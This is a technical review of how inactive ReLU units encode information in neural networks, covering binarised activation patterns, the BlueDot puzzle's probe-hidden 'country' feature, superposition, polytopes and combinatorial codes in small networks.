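Jung and colleagues used a rescaled version of the actual on/off pattern, without retraining. In a small network with five convolutional layers, the last layer's pattern gave nearly the original accuracy on CIFAR-10. They estimated that on MNIST, the first and last layers' patterns each preserved more than 90% of the information needed for classification. The middle layers' patterns did worse on both datasets. In VGG16, a larger network trained on ImageNet, the last layer's pattern also preserved accuracy well, but accuracy fluctuated from layer to layer.

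On CIFAR-10, the on/off pattern worked best in the layers with the fewest active units. This is consistent with sparse layers carrying information in which units are active and dense layers carrying it in the units' magnitudes, but the support is weak because accuracies measured without retraining are only lower bounds.

Jung and colleagues also tested whether on/off patterns preserve the location of an object. A class activation map combines the outputs of a late convolutional layer to highlight the part of an image that supports a given class. They joined four ImageNet pictures into one and checked whether the map for each picture's class highlighted the right quarter. For VGG16, maps made from on/off patterns did so in 97.4% of cases, compared with 97.0% for maps made from the full outputs. For GoogLeNet, the figures were 97.7% and 95.9%. The full outputs did better in another test, which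 removed pixels in order of their supposed importance.

*Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers* reports the clearest failures, which came from replacing the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs with ones and zeros in networks for three datasets.

| Dataset | Full outputs | Pattern, original classifier | Pattern, retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.11% | 95.38% | 98.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.40% | 38.04% | 62.39% |
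| ImageNet | 56.66% | 53.67% | 54.06% |

The difference between the last two columns is the accuracy lost to a mismatch with the old classifier. On CIFAR-10, retraining recovered 24 points but left accuracy 13 points below the original. The missing information may be in the magnitudes, or in a combination of states that a linear classifier can't use.

This is hard to reconcile with the result of Jung and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 network lost little accuracy without retraining. They rescaled their patterns, which may explain part of the difference, but scale can't explain the 13 points that remained after retraining. The networks also differed, and we can't tell which difference matters, so good results from one CIFAR-10 network don't guarantee good results from another.

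Replacing every layer at once lowered accuracy much further, to 18.15% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Guessing would give 10% and 0.1%, respectively. Each layer then receives inputs its weights were not trained on, and the errors accumulate.

The paper then trained networks to work with two activation values. It replaced the ReLU with a function that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and is flat on either side, and training favored a steeper line. By the end of training, the function was almost a step. With a true step in the last hidden layer, accuracy was 75.76% on CIFAR-10 and 56.13% on ImageNet, about the same as with full ReLU outputs. With steps in every layer, it was 72.14% on CIFAR-10 but only 43.33% on ImageNet, compared with 55.10% for the comparable ReLU network.

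A pattern of ones and zeros can hold the class information if training requires it to, but ordinary ReLU training doesn't always produce such a pattern. This method's patterns were not especially sparse, with 58% zeros in the last hidden layer on ImageNet. Some units in that layer were active for every image in certain classes and for none in others. One separated animals from artificial objects, and another separated dogs from birds, fish and reptiles.

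### Features other than the label

These experiments all use image networks, most of them small, and the latest ended by early 2022. (Jung and colleagues published in 2024 but did their work in 2020.) They mostly test for the label that the network learned to predict, which is an easy case because the last hidden layer feeds a linear classifier, so training directly separates the classes there. Training doesn't directly separate inputs by a feature such as "mentions a country" unless the network's output depends on that feature.

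A layer whose patterns identify the class very well may even be a poor place to look for other features. If every image of a seven has the same pattern, that pattern can't distinguish a slanted seven from an upright one. Perplexity gives an exact limit. Among inputs of class c, the pattern of layer l can carry at most

log₂ P(c, l)

bits about any other feature, because a pattern can't carry more information than its own entropy. With a perplexity of 1.4, the limit is about half a bit. With a perplexity of 1, it is zero, and anything the layer still represents about differences within the class must be in the magnitudes.

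That limit matters in the late layers of the networks that Davel and colleagues studied. It rules out almost nothing in the first two layers, where nearly every image had its own pattern. Larger networks may also keep more variety within a class, since Agrawal and colleagues could recognise PASCAL objects from the on/off patterns in the late layers of a network trained on different labels.

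## How did a ReLU layer hide a feature from linear probes in the BlueDot puzzle?

In 2026 BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, published a small text classifier and asked people to work out how it represents one of its features. The competition, *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, drew more than 100 correct solutions. The classifier detects with about 96% accuracy whether a text mentions a country, but at one of its hidden layers a linear probe for the same feature does no better than guessing.

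### The network and its unreadable feature

An existing sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, first turns each text into 384 numbers. Its weights stayed fixed during training. A network with five layers of weights then predicts eight yes/no features from these numbers: number, question, colour, food, sentiment, country, person and body part. The first four layers end in ReLUs. The fifth computes one weighted sum per feature, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability.

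The puzzle concerns the 64 outputs of a layer called hidden 2. *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature* points out that this is the third ReLU layer, because the numbering starts at zero. Only one more ReLU layer, hidden 3, comes between it and the final weighted sums.

Three write-ups report how well probes read "country" from hidden 2.

| Write-up | Measure | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
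|---|---|---|---|
| *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission* | Accuracy | 0.445 | 0.967 |
| *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* | Accuracy | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| *One axis and two features* | AUC | 0.487 | 0.987 |

Linear probes detect each of the other seven features with at least 0.97 accuracy. About half of the texts mention a country, so guessing would score about 0.5. The two linear accuracies are somewhat lower, but reversing every prediction of the better-documented probe, which Perduta retrained from ten random starts, would raise its accuracy to only 0.555.

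In *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle*, linear probes for "country" failed only at hidden layer 2, where they scored 0.43, compared with 0.99 at layer 1 and 0.96 at layer 3.

### Two copies before the ReLU and one after

Perduta, whose entry won second place, found that a linear probe could still read "country" from hidden 2 just before its ReLU. The linearly readable copy was in the 53 units that are off on nearly every sentence. A linear probe on their pre-activations reached an accuracy of 0.981, against 0.476 on the other 11 units. The ReLU turns those 53 pre-activations into zeros, as it did with unit 3 in the earlier three-unit layer, and this removes the linear copy.

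The network can still detect countries because the layer holds a second copy of the feature as distance from a central point. Perduta classified sentences by this distance with an accuracy of 0.931 before the ReLU and 0.948 after it, so the ReLU did not create the second copy. The weights leading into hidden 2 did not create it either, because they only compute weighted sums of hidden 1's outputs, which can rotate, stretch or flatten an arrangement of points but cannot bend it. Perduta concludes that both copies already existed in hidden 1.

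The linear copy of "country" in the 53 silent units is to be expected. Their pre-activations are 53 weighted sums of the outputs of hidden 1, from which a linear probe recovers "country" almost perfectly, and most choices of weights would preserve much of that signal. It is more surprising that a linear probe can't recover "country" from the 11 live units, since they are weighted sums of the same outputs. If they had kept a clear linear trace of "country", the probe would have found it after the ReLU, even with the other 53 silent.

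### Why would a layer end up like this?

Perduta suspects that BlueDot trained the network with a penalty whenever a linear probe at hidden 2 could decode "country". This would explain the difference between the two groups of units. The probe takes only the units' outputs as input. If it can decode the feature from a live unit, the penalty produces a gradient that changes the unit's weights. A silent unit outputs zero and blocks the gradient, so the penalty would not remove the linear copy of the feature in its pre-activation.

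BlueDot does not describe its training method on the puzzle page, but some indirect evidence supports this explanation. In *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature*, a linear probe could read "country" from this layer of a network of similar design, with an AUC of 0.9996. The AUC fell to 0.574 only after the author added several training penalties, including one of this kind. That network also had an added bottleneck in the same layer, so it did not reproduce BlueDot's setup exactly.

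BlueDot built this network for a competition and told entrants that one feature would be unusual. The network shows that a ReLU layer can remove a linear copy of a feature and leave another copy, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in networks that weren't designed as puzzles. The analyses are forum posts, mostly by single authors, and were not peer reviewed. They agree that the probe failed, which makes a mistake in that measurement unlikely, but they all studied the same network, so their agreement doesn't make the result more general. Only Perduta reported the division into 53 and 11 units.

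### The shape of the remaining copy

Perduta needed to plot the surviving copy, but 64 dimensions were too many, and so were the seven units that were enough for a non-linear probe. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, produced a shapeless blob because the other features account for much of the variation. *One axis and two features* shows how much this method can miss. A classifier that could draw curved boundaries reached an AUC of 0.86 with the first two principal components and needed about 12 to reach 0.99.

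Perduta then trained a probe that reduced the 64 outputs to k learned weighted sums and used a small non-linear network to predict "country" from those sums alone. With k = 2, the accuracy was 0.973, about the same as with all 64 outputs. The two weight vectors were 61 degrees apart and had different lengths, so Perduta made them perpendicular and equal in length before measuring any distances.

In the resulting plane, the sentences that mention a country formed four small clusters around the centre, and the others lay in a ring around them, so no straight line could separate the two groups. Perduta compares this to a dartboard with "country" in the bullseye. A sentence's direction from the centre predicted whether it was about food with an accuracy of 0.983 and its sentiment with 0.980, but it predicted whether the sentence mentioned a country with only 0.463.

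*One axis and two features* gives a different description of the same layer. Its author trained a classifier whose score for "country" included squares and products of the first eight principal components. With x as the vector of those components, the squared part of the score is

s(x) = xᵀAx,

where A is a symmetric matrix. Each eigenvalue of A shows how fast the score changes with the square of the distance along one axis. The largest in size was −8.47 and the next −2.58, so moving away from the middle of the first axis, in either direction, lowers the score for "country" most quickly. That axis alone gave an AUC of 0.944, against 0.972 for all eight.

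This direction was also close to the one a linear probe uses for "food", with a cosine of 0.87 between them. The square of a sentence's position along the food direction predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976. On this account, the sentences that mention a country lie in a slab, a region between two parallel flat boundaries, with the other sentences on both sides.

*Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* describes the "country" feature as an XOR with food. The solution takes the direction that separates "country" from "no country" among sentences about food, finds every sentence's position along it, and reverses the sign for sentences that are not about food. A linear probe for "country" then reached an accuracy of 0.93.

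### One arrangement that fits all three descriptions

A bullseye, a slab and an XOR can all describe the same simple arrangement, in which the sentences sit at four positions on the food axis, measured from the middle of the data.

| Food | Country | Position | Position × food sign | Side of its food group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | 2 | Right |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | Left |
| No | Yes | −1 | 1 | Right |
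| No | No | −2 | 2 | Left |

The sign of a sentence's position indicates whether the sentence mentions food, and the position's distance from zero indicates whether it mentions a country. Sentences that mention a country lie in the slab between −1.5 and 1.5.

The sentences about food are centred on 1.5 and the others on −1.5. A sentence lies to the right of its group's centre exactly when it has only one of the two features, food and country, so the side is their XOR. We can therefore recover the country label from the food label and the side. Multiplying the position by the food sign gives 1 for every sentence that mentions a country and 2 for every other, so a threshold at 1.5 recovers the label.

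Adding a second axis for sentiment, arranged in the same way, produces the bullseye. The sentences that mention a country form four inner clusters at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the others form four outer clusters at twice those coordinates. The direction from the centre identifies food and sentiment but does not depend on country, while the distance is about 1.4 for the inner clusters and 2.8 for the outer ones.

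Both classes have their mean at the centre, so a logistic probe fails here as it did in the earlier one-unit example. Yet the line at 1.5 on the food axis separates half of the "no country" sentences from everything else, which classifies 75% of the data correctly. The failed probes in the puzzle show that "country" has no clean linear boundary, but they don't rule out a linear boundary that does moderately well.

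*One axis and two features* tested whether the country label is a combination of two of the other seven labels. It compared country with the AND, OR and XOR of each of the 21 pairs, and the best of the 63 combinations matched it on 51.2% of texts, which is no better than chance. This shows that country is not such a combination. The result is compatible with the XOR description, because one of that description's two inputs is the side of the food group on which a sentence's activation lies, which isn't a label. In the table above, the XOR description is exactly true, even though food and country are independent and no pair of labels would pass the test. Testing the description requires looking at activations, as *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* did.

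*One axis and two features* also reports that assigning each sentence to the class with the nearer mean was right only 49.5% of the time. This result doesn't rule out a bullseye, because the rule draws a flat boundary halfway between the two means and fails whenever they nearly coincide, as they do for a bullseye and its ring. The paper's conclusion that the sentences that mention a country have no common centre therefore doesn't follow from this result.

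The activation vectors of sentences that mention a country are also shorter on average, and length alone gave an AUC of 0.79. In a ReLU layer, one might take this as a sign that more units are off. The geometry gives a simpler reason. For any class,

average squared length = squared length of the mean + total variance.

If two classes have the same mean, the one with less spread has the smaller average squared length, however many units are off.

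### How round is the bullseye?

The real arrangement is somewhere between a round target and a slab. Perduta's probe still had an accuracy of 0.947 with k = 1, which he explains by comparing the arrangement to a dartboard seen edge-on, with the bullseye as a segment in the middle of a line. The probe would be less accurate if the dartboard's outer ring were evenly filled. If the ring had twice the radius of the bullseye, a third of its points would fall within the bullseye's segment, and a rule that labels that segment "country" would be right about 83% of the time. The measured accuracy is higher because the outer sentences are spread unevenly. They must mostly avoid the directions that flatten onto the middle of the line, as the four outer clusters do in the example above.

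The second direction still helps, raising accuracy from 0.947 to 0.973 when k goes from 1 to 2. The eigenvalues in *One axis and two features* fit this too. The quadratic score is constant along an ellipse whose half-width on each axis is proportional to 1/√|λ|, where λ is that axis's eigenvalue. For 8.47 and 2.58, the ellipse is about 1.8 times as long as it is wide. Its long sides look much like the walls of a slab, and Perduta's experiments on the network also produced an elliptical boundary. The two write-ups scaled their axes differently, so the exact proportions needn't agree.

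### How the next layer makes "country" readable again

The network's last step computes only a weighted sum for each feature, so the network can predict "country" only if that feature is linearly readable at hidden 3. Perduta examined the 16 units of hidden 3 that matter most for this feature. Each unit outputs zero on one side of a line in the plane, and on the other side its output grows with distance from the line. The active sides face outwards in different directions.

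Four such units are enough for the example with eight clusters. Let u be the position on the food axis and v the position on the sentiment axis, and take

ReLU(u − 1.5), ReLU(−u − 1.5), ReLU(v − 1.5) and ReLU(−v − 1.5).

At the inner clusters, u and v are 1 or −1, so all four units are off. At each outer cluster, two units are on, each with an output of 0.5. The outputs sum to 0 for "country" and 1 for "no country", so a linear probe can separate them with a threshold of 0.5. These four units extend the pair of opposite units that computed XOR earlier, using lines that face in more directions.

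With more units, the sum becomes nearly proportional to a point's distance r from the centre. Suppose 16 units face in evenly spaced directions and their lines pass through the centre. Each unit outputs r·cos φ if this is positive and zero otherwise, where φ is the angle between the unit's direction and the point's. About half of the units are off for any given point, and the point's direction determines which ones. But the sum of the 16 outputs is between 5.03r and 5.13r in every direction.

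In BlueDot's network, the lines are unevenly spaced. The sum grows faster in some directions than in others, and Perduta says this is why the network's boundary is an ellipse instead of a circle.

The off units have opposite effects in the two layers. In hidden 2, 53 units are off for nearly every sentence, so a signal in their pre-activations disappears. In hidden 3, each of the important units is off for some sentences and on for others, and this switching turns a distance into a form that a weighted sum can use. If country sentences left all 16 units off, hidden 3 would have the kind of exact split that a linear probe can always recover. But lines through the centre would also work, and then every sentence away from the centre would turn some units on. Perduta does not report which arrangement is closer to what the layer does. The linear accuracy of 0.96 in *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle*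 doesn't show an exact split on every sentence, but it can't rule one out.

### Does the network use the plane?

A probe could find a bullseye that plays no part in the network's predictions. To check this, Perduta changed the activations at hidden 2 and ran the rest of the original network on the result. He first placed activations at points across the plane while holding the other 62 dimensions fixed. The network predicted "country" inside an ellipse around the centre and "no country" outside it.

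He then moved each sentence towards or away from the centre without changing its direction. Moving "no country" sentences inwards changed the network's prediction to "country" in 82.1% of cases, and moving "country" sentences outwards changed it to "no country" in 99.2%. The predictions for the other seven features changed in only 0.6% to 1.2% of cases. This is strong evidence that the network uses distance from the centre of this plane.

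Perduta does not explain why inward moves worked less often. The prediction may also depend on the other 62 dimensions, which would shift the boundary in the plane for some sentences. The edits may also create activations that the layer could never produce. The plane's two directions are weighted combinations of units, so moving along them can push a unit's output below zero, and a ReLU never outputs a negative value.

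In another test, which didn't depend on the probe, Perduta computed the gradient of the network's country output with respect to the 64 activations for each sentence. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations would alter that output fastest. Two dimensions contained 97.3% of the variation in these gradients across sentences, so the network's sensitivity to "country" is nearly two-dimensional.

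The gradient plane and the probe's plane had an overlap of 0.757, on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random ones about 0.18. The random value is consistent with the score being the root-mean-square cosine of the angles between the planes, since √(2/64) ≈ 0.18. If so, two planes that share one direction and are otherwise at right angles would score 0.71, so these planes could agree well on one direction, perhaps the food axis, and poorly on the other.

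The silent units may also lower the overlap. The probe's weight on a unit that is always zero does not affect the predictions, so training may leave that weight near its random starting value. With 53 such units, the random weights could tilt the probe's plane considerably. Comparing the two planes using only the live units would avoid this problem.

Finally, Perduta ablated the plane by moving every sentence to the average position in it. Accuracy for "country" fell to 0.501, while accuracy for the other features fell by at most about two percentage points. Food and sentiment survived even though direction in the plane encodes both, so the network must have other usable copies of them.

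Perduta concludes that no usable copy of "country" remains outside the plane, but the ablation is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The average position is close to the centre, where the network predicts "country", so the ablation would push nearly every sentence towards that answer. We would expect an accuracy of one half even if the other 62 dimensions held a copy too weak to outweigh that push. A new non-linear probe trained on those dimensions would be a better test.

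*Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* reports an intervention on a single direction found with distributed alignment search. This method looks for a direction along which replacing one input's value with another's changes the network's output as a proposed explanation predicts. Changing the value along this direction reportedly flipped the network's predictions. This would support the view that the predictions depend mostly on one direction, but the post gives no flip rate to compare with Perduta's.

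### What the zeros in hidden 2 account for

The 53 silent units explain why the linear copy disappears, but not the bullseye, which existed before the ReLU. A unit that outputs zero for every sentence can't affect how sentences are arranged in a plane, so the geometry that survives the ReLU must come from the 11 live units, except for the rare sentences that turn a silent unit on.

If the zeros of those 11 units separate the classes, they don't do so in the simplest way, where some set of units is all zero for every sentence in one class and at least one unit in the set is on for every sentence in the other. The earlier proof on exact splits shows that a linear probe would succeed in that case.

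A logistic probe at chance suggests that the two classes have nearly the same mean output, and the histograms in *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* also show equal means. If the means were exactly equal, no unit could be on for only one class, because its mean would be positive for that class and zero for the other. The means are only approximately equal, so a unit that turns on rarely or weakly could still be on for only one class.

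We can also estimate how much the ReLU does to the live units. For any pre-activation z,

ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z).

The last term is the amount the ReLU cuts off, which is zero when the unit is on. Perduta's linear probe on the 11 live units was at chance before the ReLU, and the probe on the whole layer was at chance after it. If the class means are equal at both points, the average amount cut off must be the same for both classes.

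It would be an odd coincidence for a linear probe to fail if the live units output zero on part of the ring but not on the bullseye. In the example with positions −2, −1, 1 and 2, a unit with pre-activation u + 1.5 is off only for the sentences at −2, where the ReLU raises its value from −0.5 to 0. The class means, which were equal before the ReLU, then differ by 0.25. If a second unit had pre-activation −u + 1.5, the two outputs would sum to 3 for "country" and 3.5 for "no country", and a linear probe would succeed. More likely, the live units stay on across most of the plane, or their zeros depend mainly on other features. In either case, the ReLU leaves the ring and bullseye mostly unchanged, and the magnitudes of the activations encode "country".

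This argument is approximate, because a probe can score at chance when the means differ slightly. It also allows partial splits, where a unit could be off more often for one class but have larger outputs for that class when it is on, which would keep the means equal. The earlier unit that outputs 1 for one class and either 0 or 2 for the other is an example. It is a slab on a single unit, with one of the outer groups at zero.

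Comparing how often each of the 11 live units fires on sentences with and without a country would show directly whether such partial splits exist. None of the three analyses of BlueDot's network reports these rates or includes a probe trained on the on/off pattern alone. Other entrants may have made these measurements, but no published write-up with the rates has been found.

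## What else have off units explained about a network's computation?

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn's solution to a 2023 puzzle similar to BlueDot's sorts a whole layer of units by the inputs that turn them on. No write-up of BlueDot's network does this for the live units. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper describes how he set the 2023 puzzle. He made up a rule for labelling MNIST digits as 0 or 1, trained a small network on the labels, and challenged others to recover the rule from the network.

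### A hidden image and its inverse

Casper's rule compares each picture with one hidden picture, a handwritten 1. It adds up the differences in brightness over all the pixels (the L1 distance). Pictures at a small or large distance get the label 1, and those at a medium distance get the label 0.

The network has two convolutional layers, followed by 200 ReLU units that feed two outputs. Heimersheim's solution, *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (posted as StefanHex, 2023), divides the 200 units into 48 that detect the hidden picture, 31 that detect its inverse (the same picture with light and dark swapped), and 121 that are "dead (useless)". If either group of detectors responds strongly enough, the network's answer is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Like the pair of opposite units that computed XOR earlier, the two groups let a weighted sum separate the middle of a range from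 both ends.

The solvers did not find the L1 distance itself. They found a score that multiplies each pixel by the hidden picture's pixel minus 0.5 and adds up the results. A band of medium scores reproduced the network's labels for 96.2% of pictures. The score and the distance are nearly equivalent. If x is a pixel's brightness between 0 and 1, and the hidden pixel c is exactly 0 or 1, then

|x − c| = c − 2x(c − 0.5),

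so the total distance is a constant minus twice the score. Only the hidden picture's grey pixels spoil the match.

To test the grouping, the solvers used causal scrubbing, which replaces each unit's activation with its activation on a different picture for which the explanation predicts the same behaviour. A dead unit can take its value from any picture. When the input doesn't resemble the hidden picture, the hidden-picture detectors can take their values from any other picture that doesn't resemble it. When the input does resemble it, they take their values from a picture with nearly the same score. The inverse detectors follow the same rule. When all 200 replacements were made at once and the matched scores differed by no more than about 1%, the network gave the same answer for 93–94% of pictures. The two labels are about equally common, so random answers would have agreed about half the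 time.

This is strong evidence for the grouping, but it doesn't show that the 121 units described as dead always output zero. The solution describes them as never active and without effect, and the test checks only the effect. A unit passes if it is always zero, because the swap replaces zero with zero, but it also passes if its output varies and hardly influences the answer. If the grouping is right, at most 121 units are dead across the dataset, and the true number could be much lower.

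Even the detectors may not be at zero when they are supposedly inactive. When the solvers set the inverse detectors to zero, almost every picture moved to label 1. Setting an off unit to zero changes nothing, so some of these units must have been nonzero on pictures they were meant to ignore. The solvers explain that the detectors' baseline is below zero. A ReLU can't output a negative number, so they may have been describing some other quantity.

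They then replaced each unit's value with its lowest value in the dataset. For pictures that resembled the inverse, doing this to the inverse detectors reduced performance to chance, while doing it to the other detectors had almost no effect. The reverse was true for pictures that resembled the hidden one.

Casper calls the solution a clear win but regrets having given out the hidden picture as a hint. With that hint, one person found the rule by experimenting with the network, without studying its internals. The hint makes the puzzle weaker evidence that such methods can discover an unknown rule, but it doesn't affect the test of the grouping.

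### Zeros that remove interference

A zero can also remove interference, a false signal that a feature is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies networks in superposition, meaning that they store more features than they have dimensions. Such a network can't keep all its feature directions at right angles, so when one feature is present, others whose directions overlap with it seem to be weakly present too.

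Their model squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx, and then tries to recover the features with

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. In the simplest case, two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, 1 and −1. If only the first is present, with a value of 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the two pre-activations are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns the second into zero, so both features are recovered exactly.

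With five features in two dimensions, each present 5% of the time, the trained directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature produces positive interference in its two neighbours, and the ReLU alone would let it through. A negative bias can stop it. Suppose every direction has a squared length of 1.447 and every bias is −0.447. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the results are

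| Feature | Before the bias | After the bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.447 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 (neighbours) | 0.447 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | −1.171 | −1.618 | 0 |

The bias also lowers the output for the feature that is present. When feature 1 has a value of 0.5, its output is 0.28, and when its value is below 0.31, its output is zero. The bias in a trained network therefore has to balance removing interference against preserving weak features, and Elhage and colleagues found only a slight negative bias.

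The method fails when features with distant directions occur together. If features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, each lowers the other's pre-activation to −0.171, so both outputs are zero. Feature 2 lies between them and receives interference from both, so its output is 0.447 although it is absent. This is tolerable only if such combinations are rare. When each of the five features is present 5% of the time, about 10% of the inputs with at least one feature have more than one.

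Elhage and colleagues trained the same model without the ReLU to test whether the ReLU was responsible. The linear model stored only as many features as it had dimensions, however rare the features were. The ReLU model did the same when features were common, but stored more as they became rarer. The comparison is convincing for this model, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, where nobody knows the features in advance.

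### What turned a unit off?

In the pentagon we know why each unit is off, because we chose the features. In a trained image network the reason has to be worked out. Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2019), in *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability*, attempt this with the local linear model described earlier, which gives the pre-activation v of any unit at an input x as

v = ŵ · x + b̂,

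where ŵ and b̂ depend only on the on/off pattern. The formula holds for off units as well. Methods that trace an answer back through the network usually skip them, because they pass nothing forward.

Szymanski and colleagues divide v among the pixels by finding c, the point nearest to x where this linear formula gives zero. Pixel j's share is (xⱼ − cⱼ)ŵⱼ, and the shares add up to v.

Unit 2 of the earlier three-unit layer has pre-activation x1 − x2 and is off at (0.4, 0.9), where v = −0.5. The nearest point on its boundary is (0.65, 0.65), so each input gets a share of −0.25. x1 raised the pre-activation, since its weight and value are both positive, but its share is negative because x1 is lower than it would be at the boundary. In general, the share of pixel j is v·ŵⱼ²/‖ŵ‖², which is never positive for an off unit. The shares show how to turn the unit on with the smallest change to the picture,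 as long as the earlier units keep their states, but they don't separate the pixels that lowered the pre-activation from those that raised it.

Szymanski and colleagues then put the shares of all the off units in a layer into one matrix and extracted its main patterns with singular value decomposition, which is closely related to principal component analysis. They did the same for the on units. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the patterns from the off units showed fine details of the images.

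On average, 48% of the units in VGG16 were inactive on ImageNet pictures. In the small network, 83% were inactive after training on MNIST and 81% after training on CIFAR-10. These shares count every position of a convolutional filter as a separate unit. They may also include units with nonzero outputs. Max pooling, which follows each of the small network's two convolutional layers, passes on only the largest output in each small group. Szymanski and colleagues define the other units in the group as inactive, whatever their output.

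Szymanski and colleagues hypothesize that off units are as informative as on units, but they don't test this. They do run a check that compares the pictures a method produces for a trained network with those for an untrained network and for one trained on random labels. If the pictures look alike, the method reveals little about what the network learned. They ran this check only on the output layer, so the detailed patterns from off units in hidden layers might look much the same in an untrained network.

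### Whole patterns as the unit of explanation

Another approach, the "polytope lens", treats the on/off pattern of many units as a single object. Interpretability researchers proposed it in 2022. A polytope here is a linear region, labeled by the on/off pattern of all the units in a series of layers.

Multiplying a layer's activations by a constant leaves their direction unchanged, but it can switch later units on or off and so change the network's answer. In one image network, scaling up the activations for a cougar changed the answer to a cheetah. The group saw this as a weakness of the common view that each feature is a direction. They suggested that a feature is instead a set of nearby regions, because two regions that share a boundary differ in the state of one unit and so usually transform their inputs in similar ways. They tested three predictions on the image network InceptionV1 and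 the language model GPT-2, which uses a smooth relative of ReLU.

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" predicted that small regions of activation space would each have a single meaning. Most clusters of activations did, including GPT-2 clusters for strings of DNA and for particular emotional states. Clustering the on/off patterns also grouped inputs with similar meanings. But nearby activations would tend to have similar meanings under almost any theory, and the paper partly acknowledges this when it says that this is why nearest-neighbour search works. The directions found by a standard method for splitting activations into parts also mostly had a single meaning. That result favours the view that features are directions, which the polytope lens was meant to improve on.

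The group next predicted that more boundaries would lie between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class. To allow for distance, they counted the units whose states differed between two pictures and divided that count by the distance between the pictures' activations. The difference was in the predicted direction and statistically significant, but small, and it became clearer in higher layers.

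The last prediction mostly failed. If crossing boundaries changes what a direction means, scaling up an activation should change the network's answer where boundaries are dense. Instead, boundaries were densest between the activation and zero, and the answer often changed far from zero, where boundaries were sparse. The dense region appeared even along random directions, but not in untrained networks.

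A more basic difficulty, raised by a reader of the proposal, is how to find what photographs taken on sunny days have in common and add it to a picture of a duck. The photographs differ in everything except the weather, so they could fall into an enormous number of regions. If a direction represents sunniness, one can just add that direction. With regions, the reader suggested, the photographs might share the states of some subset of units. One of the researchers agreed that this was a major open question and said that their clustering could not break a region's meaning into separate features. They thought it might be possible to find directions among the patterns, but expected these directions to interact, so that adding them would not always work.

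If a property fixes the states of 10 units in a layer of 64 and leaves the others free, up to 2⁵⁴ patterns share it. That can be too many regions to list, so it is more practical to list the 10 units.

### A feature as a set of units

For networks that compute Boolean functions, such short lists exist. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, propose that a feature is a code, meaning a set of units that all compute the same rule. To detect "xᵢ and xⱼ", every unit in the code computes

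ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − b).

With inputs of 0 or 1 and b = 1, the unit is on only if both inputs are 1. The negative bias removes the signal from a single input, much as it removed interference in the pentagon.

A network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden ReLU units and one output was trained to detect whether any of eight pairs of inputs was complete. The code for the pair x3 and x11 was units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and the code for x9 and x13 was units 0, 6, 8 and 14. The codes overlap, and unit 4 belongs to four of them, so you can't identify a pair from a single unit being on.

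The inputs x3 and x4 belong to different pairs, but together they turn on units 0 and 4. Two units give a weaker signal than six, and other units help cancel it. Unit 3 has a negative weight on the output and turns on when x3 and x4 are both 1. Its weights on x3 and x11 have opposite signs, so it gives a much weaker signal when x3 and x11 are both 1. Adler and colleagues call such units negative witnesses. They approximately compute XOR within each pair, since they respond when one input is present without its partner.

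Adler and colleagues tested the explanation by matching each input with the other input whose incoming weights were most similar in size, ignoring their signs. When the network had enough training data to learn its task well, this recovered nearly all the pairs without running the network on any examples. The method did rely on knowing that the inputs came in pairs.

Codes may also explain when a network fails. In another experiment, the network had 32 inputs and had to detect whether any of k groups of four was complete. A unit could serve in a group's code if its weights on all four inputs were positive and its output weight was positive too. With j hidden units and ℓ inputs, about half of the units have a positive output weight and about half of their incoming weights are positive, which gives jℓ/4 usable weights. Each place in a code needs four of them, so the average group can have about

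jℓ/(16k)

units in its code. Training errors began to accumulate when this average fell below about 2, for networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden units.

With ℓ fixed at 32, the formula becomes 2j/k, which reaches 2 exactly when there are as many groups as hidden units. The match therefore doesn't show whether the network runs out of codes or has too many groups for its units. Changing the number of inputs would separate these explanations. Adler and colleagues mention that networks can handle many more groups when each has only two inputs, which favours the explanation based on codes because smaller groups need fewer positive weights.

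### Many ANDs from one layer

A different circuit appears when the network has to compute the AND of every possible pair of inputs. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a layer of 1,000 ReLU units on 100 inputs, of which exactly three were on at a time. For each of the 4,950 pairs, a weighted sum of the layer's outputs had to recover the AND.

Each unit's incoming weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which inputs got which. For any two inputs v1 and v2, the units therefore fall into four classes. Class A has the positive weight on both, B1 only on v1, B2 only on v2, and C on neither. With a bias of 0.05 and all the other inputs at zero, their outputs are

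| Class | Neither input on | Only v1 on | Only v2 on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND of the two inputs, and it depends entirely on the off units. Before the ReLU, A + C equals B1 + B2 for every input because both sums contain the same weights and biases, so without the ReLU the last row would always be zero. When both inputs are on, the pre-activations are 0.25, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.45. The ReLU sets the three negative values to zero, which makes the two sums unequal.

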